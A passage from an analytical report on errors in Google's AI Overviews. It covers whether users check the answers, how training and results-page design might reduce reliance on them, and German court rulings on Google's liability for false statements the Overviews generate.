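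The experiment measured how well people check answers, but it provides little evidence about whether they would check at all. Participants' only task was to judge the answers, and the researchers excluded responses from people who seemed not to have used the help provided. In ordinary searching, few people open the sources. Showing the passage next to the claim might lead more people to check it, because it would remove a click, but the experiment did not test this.

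Google already does something similar. Parts of an Overview have a link symbol that opens a box of related search results, and many of the Overview's links lead to a particular passage. But a passage helps only if it is the right one, and in Oumi's test about a third of the claims had no support in the linked passages. In the experiment, the article was the standard for a correct answer, but a web page can be wrong and may contain the same mistake as the answer and so appear to confirm it.

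### Teaching people to check

Kelley and colleagues cite a proposed list of skills for AI users, including the ability to judge whether output is accurate. The list is not evidence that teaching these skills changes what people do, and the search experiments suggest that simple instruction may not be enough. Li and Aral's short explanation of how Google's AI search works had no detectable effect on average trust.

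Telling people to check chatbot answers more often may not help much if they only look for a page that agrees with the chatbot, as many may have done in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. A course could teach them to search for the question without including the chatbot's answer, and to decide beforehand what would count as evidence against that answer.

Practice with feedback on the correct answers looks more promising. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, it made students warier of a bad adviser, but less wary of one that had been right until then. The answers used in practice would therefore need to contain errors about as often as those in real use, or people could finish too trusting or too suspicious.

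### Changing the results page

Many people read Overviews because of where Google puts them, so Google can reduce reliance on them without changing what anyone believes about them. It already withholds some Overviews on sensitive topics and has removed some of the health summaries the Guardian reported on, but the audit on pregnancy and baby care shows that these limits leave many Overviews in place.

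Withholding every AI answer on a subject removes about ten right answers for each wrong one at a 9% error rate. But readers still have the ordinary search results, so they lose convenience more than information. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people whose Overviews were hidden were about as satisfied as everyone else.

An off switch would let people who dislike Overviews avoid them while leaving them on for everyone else. Google offers only the "Web" filter, which users have to select after each search. Even a permanent switch would probably do little for people who never look for it. People who distrust AI also click less when an Overview is present, which suggests that showing Overviews by default matters more than whether people can turn them off. In 2026 Google moved the default further toward AI with the "Show more" route into AI Mode.

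### The Munich ruling

Courts can give companies a stronger reason to prevent errors by holding them responsible for what their AI systems generate. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), held Google directly responsible for false statements in AI Overviews.

The case began in January, when someone searched for a publisher's online shop by name along with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The Overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It listed supposed features of the scam, such as luring customers into subscriptions they didn't know they were buying, and advised readers what to do. The model had mixed in information about other companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher or its subsidiary.

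The two publishers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later Overviews warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

The court issued an interim injunction, which applies while the dispute continues. Google may not repeat most of the statements and could be fined up to €250,000 for each violation. The order is not limited to Germany. The court rejected two of the publishers' requests, one because the statement they objected to did not appear in either Overview.

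*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains the distinction that decided the case. German courts treat an ordinary search engine as an indirect contributor to harm done by the pages it lists, so it is liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. A company is directly liable for statements it makes itself.

LG München I treated the Overviews as Google's own statements because the AI had summarised the results in its own words, organised them in its own way and, above all, made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Audits use a similar test for unsupported claims. Under the court's reasoning, poor support for an answer can have legal consequences as well as mislead readers.

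Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reasoned that search engines should have special protection because people can't make sensible use of the internet without them, and because a search company can't be expected to investigate every page it lists. The Munich judges found that neither argument applied to Overviews. People can find what they need through the links, and Google can compare an Overview with its sources without contacting the websites' owners. If Google were not liable, the publishers might also have had nobody to sue, because no website had made the false connection.

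The judges did not need to decide whether Google must check an Overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained and Google had not checked the text against its sources. They thought it might be reasonable for the duty to begin with a complaint.

### Whether readers should have checked

Google argued that users can follow the links to verify an Overview and know that they shouldn't trust AI blindly. LG München I accepted that this might be true but held that Google was still liable. German courts already apply the same principle to newspaper headlines. A publisher can be liable for a headline that makes a complete statement on its own, even if the article inside corrects it, because some people read only the front page.

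The judges also found that the Overviews contained complete statements and no sign that they might be unreliable, so users generally had no reason to check them. They said an Overview would be much less useful if everyone had to treat it as unreliable and open every link. Google was in effect presenting the feature as a way to save effort while expecting readers to check the answers themselves.

The ruling does not establish that a disclaimer would have protected Google. The Overviews already had an AI label and a menu with information about the source. A company might respond by adding a more visible warning. This could help its legal position but might not help readers much, because general warnings don't show which answers are wrong.

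Google told The Decoder that AI Overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). On 12 June it also told Reuters that the German case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that it planned to appeal (Foo, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026).

### How far liability could help

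Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view of Google's role. A perfume company had brought a case over Overviews and AI Mode answers that named cheap imitations of branded perfumes. LG Berlin II (2026) refused to stop Google from mentioning the brands because it found that Google did not control the content of the answers and was not using the trademarks in its own advertising or other commercial communication.

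The two decisions are partly compatible because they apply different laws. Trademark law required the Berlin court to ask whether Google used the brand names commercially, while the Munich court had to decide who had made a damaging false statement. But the courts disagree about Google's control over the AI. The Munich judges held Google responsible partly because only Google could influence the algorithms. The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes the Berlin approach as arguably closer to how AI search works, and warns that holding companies responsible for every answer could lead them to restrict too much.

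That restriction would be the main drawback for readers, since a cautious company might also withhold accurate answers, such as a warning about a real scam. Google argued at the Munich hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the court noted that Google had offered no evidence for this.

According to Vetrugno, a Hamburg court applied principles similar to the Munich court's in a September 2025 ruling on a chatbot's invented claim, and a higher court in Hamm found a comparable duty under unfair-competition law in May 2026. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle the question nationwide.

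Even if that court agrees with the Munich court, the rule would cover only some errors. The publishers could sue because the Overviews damaged their reputation. Getting a museum's opening year wrong damages nobody's reputation, and neither does bad dietary advice for people with pancreatic cancer, though patients who follow it may be harmed. The Munich ruling gives Google a reason to check what its Overviews claim about companies, but much less reason to check other claims.
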